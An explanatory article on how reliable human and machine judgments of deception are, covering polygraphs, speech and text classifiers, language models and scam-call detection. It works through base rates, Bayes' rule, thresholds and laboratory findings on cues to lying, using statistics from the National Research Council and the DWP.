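# How reliable are machine judgments that a person is trying to deceive?

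## What it means to judge that a person is deceiving

Lie detection is the attempt to tell, from a person's body, voice, face or words, whether that person is trying to deceive. Researchers began using instruments for this early in the twentieth century. In 1917 the psychologist William Marston reported that blood pressure rose when people lied, and he attributed the rise to fear. Other writers described it as arousal or excitement. The polygraph takes the same approach, recording blood pressure, sweating and breathing together. A committee of scientists reviewed it for the US government and found that nobody had properly tested a theory of how lying produces the readings. The committee's report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), is still a good guide to the field because most of the newer instruments rest on the same assumption, that people with something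 to hide respond differently from people without.

Several kinds of system now make such judgments:

- In a polygraph test, an examiner or a computer scores the changes in a person's blood pressure, sweating and breathing from one question to the next.
- Voice analysis software scores features of speech such as pitch, pauses and hesitation as signs of stress or effort.
- Face and eye trackers use a camera to pick up small movements that supposedly accompany lying, such as the pressed lips and particular smiles that researchers discuss in *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection*.
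- Text classifiers learn, from statements that people have already labelled true or false, which patterns of wording go with each label, and then label new statements.
- Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text and will give a verdict on a statement if a user asks for one.
- Scam-call software on a phone follows a conversation as it happens and warns the owner if it resembles known frauds.

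### What counts as deception

Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false, so honest mistakes do not count. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone else something they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement may even be true, because the definition depends on what the speaker believes and intends. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his interrogators, even though the comrade happens to be there.

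A person can also try to deceive without lying. Suppose a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for attempts that succeed. A machine that listens to a caller cannot determine whether anyone will believe the caller, so it judges whether the caller is trying to deceive.

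False information given in good faith is common enough that government accounts record it separately from fraud. Each year Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks a random sample of benefit claims for overpayments. It records fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, could reasonably be expected to understand how it affected the claim, and left evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. Without that evidence or suspicion it records claimant error, and if the mistake was its own, official error. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at 2.2% of benefit spending for fraud, 0.6% for claimant error and 0.4% for official error. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, the department also found overpayments worth 3.6% of spending to people whom it would not reasonably expect to know that they had a change to report.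 That is more than the benefit's headline overpayment rate of 2.3%, which covers fraud and both kinds of error but excludes these cases.

Neither nervousness nor inconsistency is enough to show that a person is deceiving. Honest people also feel nervous in interviews, because they may fear that nobody will believe them (Vrij and Fisher, 2020, *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*). A witness whose account conflicts with the physical evidence may be lying, but may also have seen, interpreted or remembered the event wrongly (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020, *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*).

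Fraud risk describes a situation and only indirectly a speaker. McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that the companies Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud checks to live conversations, along with checks for AI agents. Such checks assess who or what is on the line. They might rate a customer with a new phone and a bad connection as risky even though the customer hasn't tried to mislead anyone.

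### From signal to verdict

Instruments detect deception only indirectly, through cues, which are observable features of speech, voice, face, body or text that supposedly differ between liars and truth-tellers. A cue is treated as evidence of a mental state, and the mental state as evidence of deception. In the National Research Council's account of the polygraph, for example, lying leads to psychological arousal, which leads to bodily arousal, which the sensors record. A scoring method then combines the recordings into an index, which is the basis for a verdict on the person's truthfulness.

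Other systems follow the same chain of inference with different steps, and stress is only one candidate for the middle step. The four-factor theory of Zuckerman and colleagues, which *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* summarises, lists arousal, emotions such as guilt and anxiety, mental effort, and liars' attempts to control their own behaviour. A text classifier may have no explicit middle step, since it goes straight from wording to label. But the label is still a claim about what the writer believed, and unless something in liars' minds regularly produces that wording, there is little reason to expect the classifier to work on new people. Scam-call software has an easier task, because the conversation itself can reveal the scam. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who asks for payment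 in gift cards to complete a delivery.

The first link in the chain, between the lie and the state of mind, can fail. According to the National Research Council, the victim of a violent crime may respond strongly to a question about it while answering truthfully, whereas someone lying about something trivial may respond very little. Someone who has suffered from a false accusation may react to a new one with the same anger or fear. The committee also worried about stigma, because in experiments members of racially stigmatised groups showed stronger cardiovascular signs of threat in settings where negative stereotypes were likely to apply. Those experiments involved no lying or lie detection, so extending the finding to polygraph tests is an inference, though the two settings look worryingly similar, with sensors, a formal procedure and difficult questions in both.

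The judgment can also fail because the same state of mind doesn't always produce the same signal. People's bodies differ, and heart rate and skin conductance sometimes move in opposite directions in the same person. In speech, liars might hesitate more because lying takes mental effort, or less because they know hesitation looks bad and guard against it. *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive* includes findings in both directions. Some studies in *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* found that leg movements increased with lying, while others found that they decreased. Software that measures any of these signals has to assume which way lying will change them. Liars do feel more nervous on average, but they generally manage not to look it.

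Even if both of these links held, and liars did give a stronger signal, the last step, inferring deception from the signal, would still be a problem. An experimenter who tells people to lie and then measures them learns how often liars give the signal. An examiner testing a stranger needs to know how often people who give the signal are liars. These two probabilities can be very different, and lawyers call confusing them the prosecutor's fallacy. The National Research Council thought that only a test about as accurate as DNA matching would let anyone treat the result as close to the truth. It added that more precise sensors would not remove the difficulty, because the ambiguity lies in what the signal means.

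### Demeanour and claim

Everything in that chain concerns demeanour, which is how a person looks and sounds while speaking, or its written equivalent. Demeanour is distinct from the claim, which is what the person asserts. If a caller to a benefits phone line says that she lives alone, software can score the strain in her voice, or a member of staff can look up who else has registered at her address. Only the second method checks whether she lives alone. Judging a transcript falls between these methods. A transcript removes the voice and face but keeps the style of telling, so a classifier or language model given only the transcript can judge just that style and the general plausibility of the story.

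Two of Google's Android features show the difference between judging deception from speech and checking where a call comes from. Scam Detection listens for what Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* calls "speech patterns commonly associated with fraud" and warns the owner if a scam seems likely. Google's *Use Scam Detection* acknowledges that it is "not 100% accurate". The other feature checks for callers who fake a contact's number. The two phones exchange a silent signal that shows whether the call really comes from the contact's device, regardless of how the caller sounds.

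Facts can also help a test that measures bodily reactions. In a concealed information test, the examiner asks about a detail that only someone involved in the crime would know, such as the sum stolen, and lists the true figure with four false ones. An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the true figure. The National Research Council puts the chance of this happening on five such questions in a row at 0.00032. The test looks for knowledge, so an honest witness who knew the sum would fail it too. It is also useless for general screening, where there is no specific event to ask about.

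Checking the caller's claim that she lives alone can establish that it is false, but not that she was lying, since she may have misunderstood whether a son who is home from university counts. Somebody still has to infer her intention, though they now know that there is a false claim to explain.

### Measuring how often the verdict is right

Suppose the phone line takes 1,000 calls in a week, and software scores each call from 0 to 100 and flags the caller if the score is above 60. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

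Measuring how well the software does requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of whether each caller was trying to deceive. Suppose investigators check every claim thoroughly and find 100 deceivers and 900 honest callers. An honest caller is a person who tells the service the truth but whom the service still assesses for deception. The week then looks like this.

| | Trying to deceive | Honest | Total |
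|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people in a given setting who are deceptive, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of deceivers whom the system flags, here 70 in 100, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest people whom it flags, here 180 in 900, or 20%. Many studies instead give specificity, the share of honest people whom the system does not flag, here 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged callers who are deceiving, here 70 in 250, or 28%. It falls further as deceivers become rarer.

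The cut-off at 60 is the threshold. If the service lowers it to 50, the software might catch 85 of the deceivers while flagging 330 of the honest callers. The software has not changed; the service has accepted more false accusations in return for fewer missed lies. The National Research Council described polygraph thresholds as policy choices in this sense, and encountered little awareness of the idea among the agencies that ran the tests.

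A human agent on the same line might believe 950 of the 1,000 callers almost regardless of what they say. This tendency to call statements true whether or not they are is truth bias, and the opposite tendency is lie bias. Both are different from skill at telling lies from truth. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested language models that were given different psychological theories of lying. Depending on the theory, the models called between 32.2% and 88.1% of statements true, while their accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8%.

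Vendors and researchers rarely have data like the week in the table. More often they run a balanced test, in which half of the statements are lies, so guessing scores 50%. They may also test a system on the same data it was trained on. Independent data, collected separately from the training data, give a fairer idea of how the system will perform with new callers.

Ground truth is the hardest part to get. In a laboratory, experimenters know who lied because they told them to, but the participants have little to lose. In the field, the stakes are real but the truth is often unknown. The National Research Council found that field studies of the polygraph often lacked a clear, independent determination of the truth, and that some included cases whose outcome the polygraph examination had itself affected. Official records have the same weakness. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note*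 (2026) explains that suspicion of intent is enough for its statistical label of fraud, a much lower bar than proof in court, and that the department assumes fraud if a claimant fails to supply evidence and the claim ends. The department recently began to check people who returned to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and to remove the assumed fraud if they produced the evidence. That change reduced the fraud estimate for the previous year by £130 million. A developer who had used the old labels as ground truth would have trained a machine on data that marked some of these people as deceivers.

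So the evidence for any of these systems has to show how often its verdicts are right, for whom, and compared with what. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate have to be reported separately, because one overall figure can hide a poor result on either. Results also have to be broken down by group, because the average can look respectable while anxious callers or members of a stigmatised group receive most of the false accusations.

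Some officials at the US Department of Energy thought their polygraph screening was highly accurate because, of the first 2,000 employees tested, all 85 whose results indicated deception later admitted to a minor security infraction. But the National Research Council had often been told that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. To learn whether the polygraph had contributed anything, the department would have had to question some of the employees who passed as it had questioned those who failed, and count how many of them also confessed.

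## What an accuracy figure means when few people lie

Hardly any of the people tested in the Department of Energy's screening programme were likely to be spies, a further difficulty that better testing could only partly have reduced. To show how much this matters, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, all taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen spy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The committee thought 0.90 was higher than anyone should expect from a real polygraph. It then calculated the results for several score thresholds.

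| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Catches 50% of spies | 5 | 5 | 340 | 1.4% |
| Catches 20% of spies | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

An agency has to investigate 1,606 people, nearly all of them loyal, to catch 8 of the 10 spies. It can reduce the false alarms to 39, but then 8 of the spies pass.

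The National Research Council also calculated results for 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the threshold that catches 80% of the guilty, 4,800 suspects fail, and 4,000 of them, or 83%, are guilty. The test is no more accurate for suspects than for employees, since 80% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent fail in both groups. The results differ because almost all the employees are innocent, so about 1,600 of the 9,990 loyal employees fail along with only 8 spies, compared with 800 of the 5,000 innocent suspects.

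### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. In words, the chance that a flagged person is deceiving depends on how common deceivers were to begin with, as well as on how often the system flags deceivers and honest people. As a formula, the positive predictive value is

(base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + share of honest people × false-positive rate).

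The part before the division sign is the flagged deceivers, and the part after it is everyone who gets a flag.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a person is deceiving after a failed test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the committee's test at the 80% threshold, the ratio is 80 ÷ 16, or 5. A suspect starts at 1 to 1, so a failed test makes the odds 5 to 1 that he is guilty. Because an employee starts at 1 to 999, the same result raises the odds only to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200.

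### Ten thousand callers

The same calculation applies to a phone line. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 text classifiers and estimated that they are right 74.4% of the time in a balanced test. That figure doesn't show how the errors divide between liars and honest people, so this example assumes that a system is right about 74.4% of each group. It also assumes that the system does as well on real callers as in the studies, which is probably generous. If 10,000 people call and 2% of them are trying to deceive, the results are as follows.

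| | Deceiving | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 149 | 2,509 | 2,658 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 7,291 | 7,342 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 149 of the 2,658 flagged callers, or 5.6%, are deceiving. Before the test, the odds that a caller is deceiving are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 74.4 ÷ 25.6, or about 2.9, and so raises them to about 1 to 17. Among callers who are not flagged, 0.7% are deceiving, so a pass is mildly reassuring, though 98% of callers were honest to begin with.

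The next table varies the accuracy and the base rate. The lower accuracy, 54.6%, comes from tests of language models.

| Accuracy on each group | Base rate | Deceivers flagged | Honest callers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.4% | 2% | 149 | 2,509 | 5.6% |
| 54.6% | 2% | 109 | 4,449 | 2.4% |
| 74.4% | 20% | 1,488 | 2,048 | 42.1% |
| 54.6% | 20% | 1,092 | 3,632 | 23.1% |

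If 2% of callers are deceiving, a caller flagged with 54.6% accuracy has a 2.4% chance of deceiving. The service would do almost as well by picking callers at random. Even if one caller in five were deceiving, most of the people the better system flagged would be honest.

The assumption of equal accuracy on both groups matters less than it might seem. A system could also average 74.4% by catching 60% of deceivers and clearing 88.8% of honest callers. At the 2% base rate, about 10% of its flags would then be correct. If those two rates were swapped, about 4% would be correct.

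For half of the flags to be correct at the 2% base rate, the system could flag only 149 of the 9,800 honest callers, the same as the number of deceivers it flags. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 25.6% to about 1.5% without any loss of sensitivity. A system equally accurate on honest callers and deceivers would need to be right 98% of the time, because half of its flags are correct exactly when its accuracy equals the share of callers who are honest.

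### What moving the threshold can do

A service could try to flag fewer honest people by raising its threshold. A receiver operating characteristic curve shows the effect by plotting the share of deceivers caught against the share of honest people flagged at every possible threshold. The accuracy index is the area under this curve. For a test with an index of 0.80, the National Research Council marks three points on the curve. A "friendly" threshold catches 50% of deceivers and flags 12% of honest people, a "balanced" one is right about 72.5% of each group, and a "suspicious" one catches 88% of deceivers and flags half of honest people. Among the 10,000 callers, 2% of whom are deceivers, the share of correct flags would be 7.8%, 5.1% and 3.5% respectively. Raising the threshold reduces the number of people the service accuses, but almost all of them are still honest.

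Psychologists often report an effect size, d, instead of a curve. The effect size is the difference between liars' and truth-tellers' average scores on some measure, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread within each group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best threshold for a balanced test is halfway between the two averages, d/2 standard deviations from each. This threshold correctly classifies a share Φ(d/2) of each group, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

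Loconte and colleagues use this formula to put older results on the same scale as their own. Software that counts categories of words had an effect size of 0.26 (measured as Hedges' g, a version of d adjusted for small samples), which corresponds to 55.2% accuracy. Counting the checkable details in a statement had an effect size of 0.49, or 59.7% accuracy. So an effect that sounds respectable in a psychology journal can mean accuracy only five or ten percentage points above guessing. Converting accuracy back to effect size, 74.4% corresponds to a d of about 1.3 and 54.6% to about 0.23.

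Under the bell-curve model, with a d of 1.3 and a 2% base rate, half of the flags are correct only when the threshold is so high that the system catches just four or five of the 200 deceivers. Real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out, so this count is only a rough estimate. The National Research Council gave the same caution about its own use of the model, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

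The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a deceiver and wrongly flagging an honest caller were equally bad, the service should flag a caller only when a deceiver would be at least 49 times as likely as an honest person to get that score, because there are 49 honest callers for each deceiver. To justify flagging everyone whose score points even slightly towards deception, the service would have to regard missing a deceiver as 49 times as bad as flagging an honest caller. Missing a spy in a weapons laboratory might be that bad, but that is harder to argue for someone who understates their savings. Either way, the service should have to state that judgment openly. The National Research Council didn't think anyone could measure all the drawbacks of polygraph screening on one scale, and left elected officials to weigh them.

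Even with better thresholds, the number of honest people flagged for each deceiver caught would still depend mainly on the base rate, the share of people who are deceiving. The National Research Council calculated this number for tests that catch 80% of deceivers. When 1 person in 1,000 is deceiving, raising the accuracy index from 0.60 to 0.90 cuts the number from 741 to 208. When 1 person in 100 is deceiving, it is 73 even with an index of 0.60.

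### Losing to a rule that calls everyone honest

Somebody who declared all 10,000 callers honest would be right 9,800 times, while the system in the example is right 7,440 times. Loconte and colleagues found the same problem in their data. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, worse than the 90% they would have scored by always guessing the more common kind. The researchers point out that the models make too little use of the imbalance. A classifier that fully accounted for the base rate would need much stronger evidence to give the rarer answer.

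Any accuracy figure that comes without a base rate can mislead. In the committee's table, the threshold that lets 8 of the 10 spies pass classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody would score 99.9%. Examiners who set aside the charts they find hardest as inconclusive, and count only the rest, will also look more accurate than they are. Across nine sets of data from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the National Research Council found that the share of tests with no verdict ranged from 0 to 50%.

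A system can still be useful if it is less accurate overall than the rule that calls everyone honest, because that rule never catches anybody. In the example, flagged callers are nearly three times as likely to be deceiving as callers in general. Whether that helps depends on what the service does with the callers it flags.

### When a flag only triggers a second check

The National Research Council advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never directly to action against the employee. Doctors follow up on mammograms in the same way. Mammograms produce many false alarms, and a biopsy then separates most of them from the cancers.

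This can work well for the phone line. Suppose staff look up the records of all 2,658 flagged callers, and that the records, to use invented numbers, correctly identify 95% of the deceivers and wrongly implicate 1% of the honest callers. Then 141 deceivers and 25 honest callers remain under suspicion, so 85% of the remaining suspects are deceivers. Staff check about 18 callers for each deceiver among those flagged, compared with 50 if they checked at random. But nearly all of the reliability comes from the records, and the software is only used to choose whom to check first. It also misses 51 deceivers, who are never checked.

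If two checks are independent, the share of deceivers flagged by both is the product of their sensitivities, and the share of honest callers flagged by both is the product of their false-positive rates, as the National Research Council sets out. Independence here means that the second check is no more likely to flag an honest caller whom the software has already flagged than one whom it hasn't. If a second system were independent of the software and just as accurate, the two would both flag 111 deceivers and 642 honest callers, so 15% of the double flags would be correct. For more than half of the final flags to be correct, the service would need four such checks in a row, and by then it would have missed 139 of its 200 deceivers.

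A second listener who judges the same call is not independent of the software, because a caller's stammer, for example, can lead both to the same error. Suppose the second check upholds the flag for 90% of the flagged deceivers and 80% of the flagged honest callers. Then 134 deceivers and about 2,007 honest callers remain, and the share of correct flags rises only from 5.6% to 6.3%. If the second check repeats all of the first one's errors, the share stays at 5.6%, and each of the 2,509 flagged honest callers now has two verdicts against them.

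Agreement between the checks can make this worse, because it looks like confirmation. The National Research Council argued that if each polygraph examiner sees what the previous one decided, they will disagree less, and the final decision will probably be less accurate. Staff who open a file marked "high risk" are in much the same position.

The National Research Council's committee knew of no more accurate test that could follow the polygraph. The only good way to check a result was a full investigation, which is slow and expensive, and agencies limited the number of investigations by failing very few people. When the Defense Department tested 8,784 people, only 290 gave significant responses or provided substantive information. The Council inferred that most major security threats who took the test would have passed.

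A flag can also harm the person flagged while the second check is pending. The National Research Council cites a commission led by the former FBI director William Webster, which found that the CIA had at one point accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, although nobody had established that they had done anything wrong.

Some services treat any one warning out of many as enough, rather than requiring a second check. The National Research Council shows that this raises the false-positive rate above that of any single test. If the false-positive rate is 25.6% per call and errors are independent from call to call, an honest person who calls five times a year has a 77% chance of being flagged at least once. If the errors aren't independent, because the software reacts to something lasting such as an accent, some honest callers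 will be flagged nearly every time and others hardly ever.

### How often people lie

What an accuracy figure means depends on the base rate, which nobody has measured in most settings. The rate is lowest in security screening. The National Research Council cited one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and thought the rate of major threats in the security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. It estimated that the rate was usually above 10% in criminal investigations, where police test only people they already suspect.

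In everyday life people lie more often than that, but very unevenly. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, including small and kind ones. The average was 1.65, but 59.9% reported none, and 5.3% told half of all the lies. Serota and Levine (2014), in *A Few Prolific Liars*, found a similar pattern among 2,980 adults in the United Kingdom. By their statistical definition, 9.7% were prolific liars, who told at least five lies a day and accounted for about 43% of the total. Only 20.7% of the sample said they told any "big" lies on an average day.

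People might lie about how much they lie. Serota and Levine cite a Dutch experiment that tested this by letting some survey participants roll a die in private and report the result for money. Those who had admitted to more lies also reported higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39. That is decent support for ranking people from honest to dishonest by their survey answers, but it can't confirm the number of lies they reported.

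The skew matters for screening because the average describes so few people, a point the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Levine works, makes in its account of a later study. If a few people tell most of the lies, a typical caller is less likely to be lying than the average suggests, and a flag on that caller is more likely to be wrong. If the prolific liars call more often, the share of calls that involve lying can also differ a good deal from the share of callers who lie. And a survey that counts compliments and excuses is weak evidence of how many people would lie to get money from the government.

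Fraud statistics come closer to that but still don't measure it. DWP estimates that fraud accounts for 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit and 0.0% of spending on the State Pension, so using one threshold for both benefits would make little sense. These are shares of money, and a few large frauds or many small ones could produce the same figure. DWP also reports that 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims are overpaid, but that count includes honest mistakes and the department's own errors. The 20% base rate in the table above is therefore roughly what a service would get if it treated every overpaid Universal Credit claimant as a liar.

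Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners, shows why overpaid claims can't all be counted as lies. A third of claims are overpaid, but claimants' honest mistakes cost more than fraud does, and more than half of the overpayments are less than £10 a week. Choosing which claims to review doesn't solve the problem either. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the Department for Work and Pensions' Targeted Case Review found 20% of the claims it examined in 2024-25 to be incorrect, fewer than the department had expected, and an incorrect claim may not involve a lie.

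Even a reliable count of fraudulent claims would not give the base rate of lying on a phone line. Someone with a fraudulent claim may call to change an address and say nothing false, and someone with a valid claim may lie about why they missed an appointment. To find the rate, the service would have to take a random sample of all calls, flagged and unflagged, and investigate what each caller said.

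## Laboratory studies of how liars and truth-tellers differ

Psychologists who study lying in the laboratory avoid the problem of an unknown base rate of lying by setting it themselves, usually at one half. They also know who lied, so they can look for any differences between liars and truth-tellers. Most of what is known about cues to deception comes from several hundred such experiments.

### The standard experiment

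In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) followed the usual design. They recorded interviews in which 14 people each described one real and one invented bad experience, such as an accident, a crime or a loss, in answer to the same open questions. The speakers were acquaintances of the research assistants, who could therefore confirm which story was true. Each statement lasted about a minute and a half. Then 246 other people each watched, heard or read eight statements, four true and four false, and decided whether each speaker was lying.

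Researchers use recordings like these in two ways. Some code the behaviour to find out whether a cue exists, counting the pauses, smiles or details in each statement and comparing the counts for lies and truths. Others, like Bogaard and colleagues, ask observers to guess whether each statement is a lie, to find out whether people can use the cues.

The main weakness of the design is that the liars are following instructions and have little to lose. Outside the laboratory, people who lie badly may avoid lying when they can, so an experiment that makes everybody lie could include worse liars than an investigator would meet. The experiments could also make lies seem harder to detect than they are, because frightened liars might give themselves away more. Interrogators and some researchers have raised this second objection. O'Sullivan and colleagues, whom Hartwig and Bond (2014) quote in *Lie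 Detection from Multiple Cues*, called the finding that observers perform near chance a "mistaken conclusion".

Small samples are another weakness. Levine (2021) compares the statements an observer judges to the items on a true/false test, which is a poor measure when it is short. An observer who guesses on eight statements will get at least six right about one time in seven. Bogaard and colleagues followed Levine's advice to collect about 500 judgments for each format (video, audio and transcript), but chance can still move the result by about four percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the gap between guessing and the 54% that observers usually achieve. The true uncertainty is larger because everyone in the study judged the same 14 speakers.

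Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, point out that observers gain an advantage from judging a series of statements. After hearing several, an observer starts to learn how long and detailed they tend to be, and can judge the next one against the others. An investigator with a single statement can't make this comparison. Brennen and Magnussen suggest asking each observer for only one judgment, or reanalysing old experiments using only each observer's first decision.

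### Faint cues and poor guesses

A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, which pooled the results of 120 studies, is the starting point for most later work. It examined 158 possible cues to lying. Nearly three-quarters had no link to lying, and most of the rest had only a weak one. Gaze aversion, fidgeting, blushing and speech disturbances were not useful cues. Liars talked for slightly less time and gave fewer details, and their stories were less plausible and less logically ordered. Their pupils were wider and their voices higher, which suggests some tension.

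Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, expressed 57 of these cues as correlations with lying, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The average strength, ignoring direction, was 0.09. The amount of detail in a statement was one of the stronger cues, at −0.20. Under the bell-curve conversion in the previous section, someone who judged by detail alone would be right about 58% of the time in a balanced test, and someone who used a cue of average strength about 54%. The 0.09 average is probably too high, because chance gives worthless cues small positive or negative correlations, and ignoring direction counts both as strength.

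People judging unaided tell lies from truths about as accurately as the average cue does. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which reflects very little skill and a tendency to believe what people say, known as truth bias. Police officers and others who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

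If people with those two rates judged the 10,000 callers from the previous section, of whom 2% are deceiving, they would flag 94 deceivers and 3,822 honest callers. This means 2.4% of their flags would be correct, the same as for the weaker system in that example. Their overall accuracy would rise to about 61%, because they tend to believe people and nearly all the callers are honest.

### Why people guess badly

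People might guess badly because they look for the wrong cues, or because the right cues are too weak to help. Hartwig and Bond's 2011 paper compares these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for studying how people judge something hidden from signs they can observe. The model puts the speaker on one side, the judge on the other and the cues in between. If the errors on the two sides are unrelated, the correlation between lying and being judged a liar is the product of three numbers:

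0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The figure of 0.36 measures how well the cues together predict lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same cues predict the judges' verdicts, and so how consistently judges use them. The 0.93 measures how closely the two predictions match, and it would be low if judges gave weight to the wrong cues.

If training corrected every mistaken belief about the cues, accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.23. If the judges also became perfectly consistent, it would reach 0.36, the most the cues allow. For comparison, Hartwig and Bond use 249 studies of judgments about other matters, in which cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

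The 0.93 is less solid than it looks because Hartwig and Bond could not calculate it for individual studies. They divided 0.21 by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of experiments, so the equation balances by construction. Separate evidence does support the same conclusion. The cues that went with lying were largely the ones that made observers suspicious, with a correlation of 0.72 across 25 samples where researchers had measured both.

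Observers put far too much weight on what they see and hear. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with their verdicts but only 0.09 with lying. They tended to distrust speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and to trust people with baby faces (−0.37 with suspicion). Any system that learned from human verdicts would learn these tendencies too. Eye contact had a fairly small effect on the verdicts, although avoiding it was the sign of lying that people named most often in 51 of 58 countries.

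Bogaard and colleagues recently tested whether people who know more about verbal cues to deception judge statements more accurately. Before judging the statements, participants answered questions about 17 cues, such as contradictions and the amount of detail, and got 5.5 right on average. Participants who knew more rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but their ratings of lies were no better (0.01). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge had no significant effect on accuracy for either kind of statement. Whether they had a video, an audio recording or a transcript also made no difference.

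### Combining the cues

Even if people can't use weak cues well, a formula might do better by combining several. Hartwig and Bond (2014) tested this by collecting every study they could find that predicted lying statistically from two or more cues. They found 144 samples with 26,866 messages. On average, the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with actual lying.

That figure is too high, because the analysts already knew which statements were lies when they fitted the formulas. Fitting ten worthless cues to 64 people, the average number in these studies, gives a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. Hartwig and Bond therefore estimated how well the formulas would do on new statements and got a correlation of 0.42, which corresponds to 67.86% accuracy. Their 2011 figure of 0.36, from a smaller set of studies that used corrected results, corresponds to about 65%.

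Neither figure comes from testing the formulas on new people. For the 2014 estimate, Hartwig and Bond put the average study's numbers into a correction formula, a rougher method. They also say that the statistical approach works only where researchers have many lies and truths told in similar situations and know which are which. Few phone lines could meet that condition. If one did, and the 68% accuracy held for both liars and truth-tellers, about 4% of the callers it flagged would be lying if 2% of all callers were.

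Combining cues improved only modestly on the strongest single cue. In the 114 samples where Hartwig and Bond could identify that cue, its correlation with lying averaged 0.43, compared with 0.52 for all the cues together. Picking the strongest cue after seeing the results also inflates its correlation, so this comparison is uncertain too.

### How the same results could come from cues that don't work

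The psychologist Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that many of the reported cues may be much weaker than they look, or not real at all. He used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates thousands of imaginary studies under conditions that the researcher sets. The example below illustrates his reasoning with a made-up cue that has no connection with lying, and its numbers are not Luke's.

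1. A researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The two groups will differ a little by luck. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, the difference has to reach an effect size of about 0.64, and luck alone produces one that large in 1 study out of 20.
2. Suppose researchers run 1,000 such studies. About 50 will be significant. If journals publish all of those but only one in five of the other 950, there will be 240 papers, and more than a fifth of them will report a cue that seems to work.
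3. A reviewer then averages the papers on each cue. With only three papers, one showing an effect of 0.7 and two showing 0.1, the average is 0.3, which looks like a weak but real cue.
4. Researchers repeat this for more than a hundred cues. Most averages will be close to zero and a few will look respectable, which is also how the real literature looks.

Luke compared simulated results with the actual ones. According to Brennen and Magnussen, assuming only a slight bias towards publishing significant results was enough to make the actual results indistinguishable from those he would expect if people had no usable cues.

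Small studies also make it hard to recognise a cue that works. If a cue has a true effect size of 0.2, a study with 20 people in each group will find a significant difference only about one time in ten, compared with one time in 20 for a worthless cue. A significant result is therefore weak evidence that the cue is real. For the real cue, such a result also overstates the effect at least threefold, because a measured effect must be at least 0.64 to be significant.

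Two patterns in the data fit this explanation. The more often researchers had studied a cue, the weaker the evidence that it worked, as one would expect if early successes were luck. Researchers had also defined and coded the same cue in many different ways, which gave each of them several chances to find a version that seemed to work.

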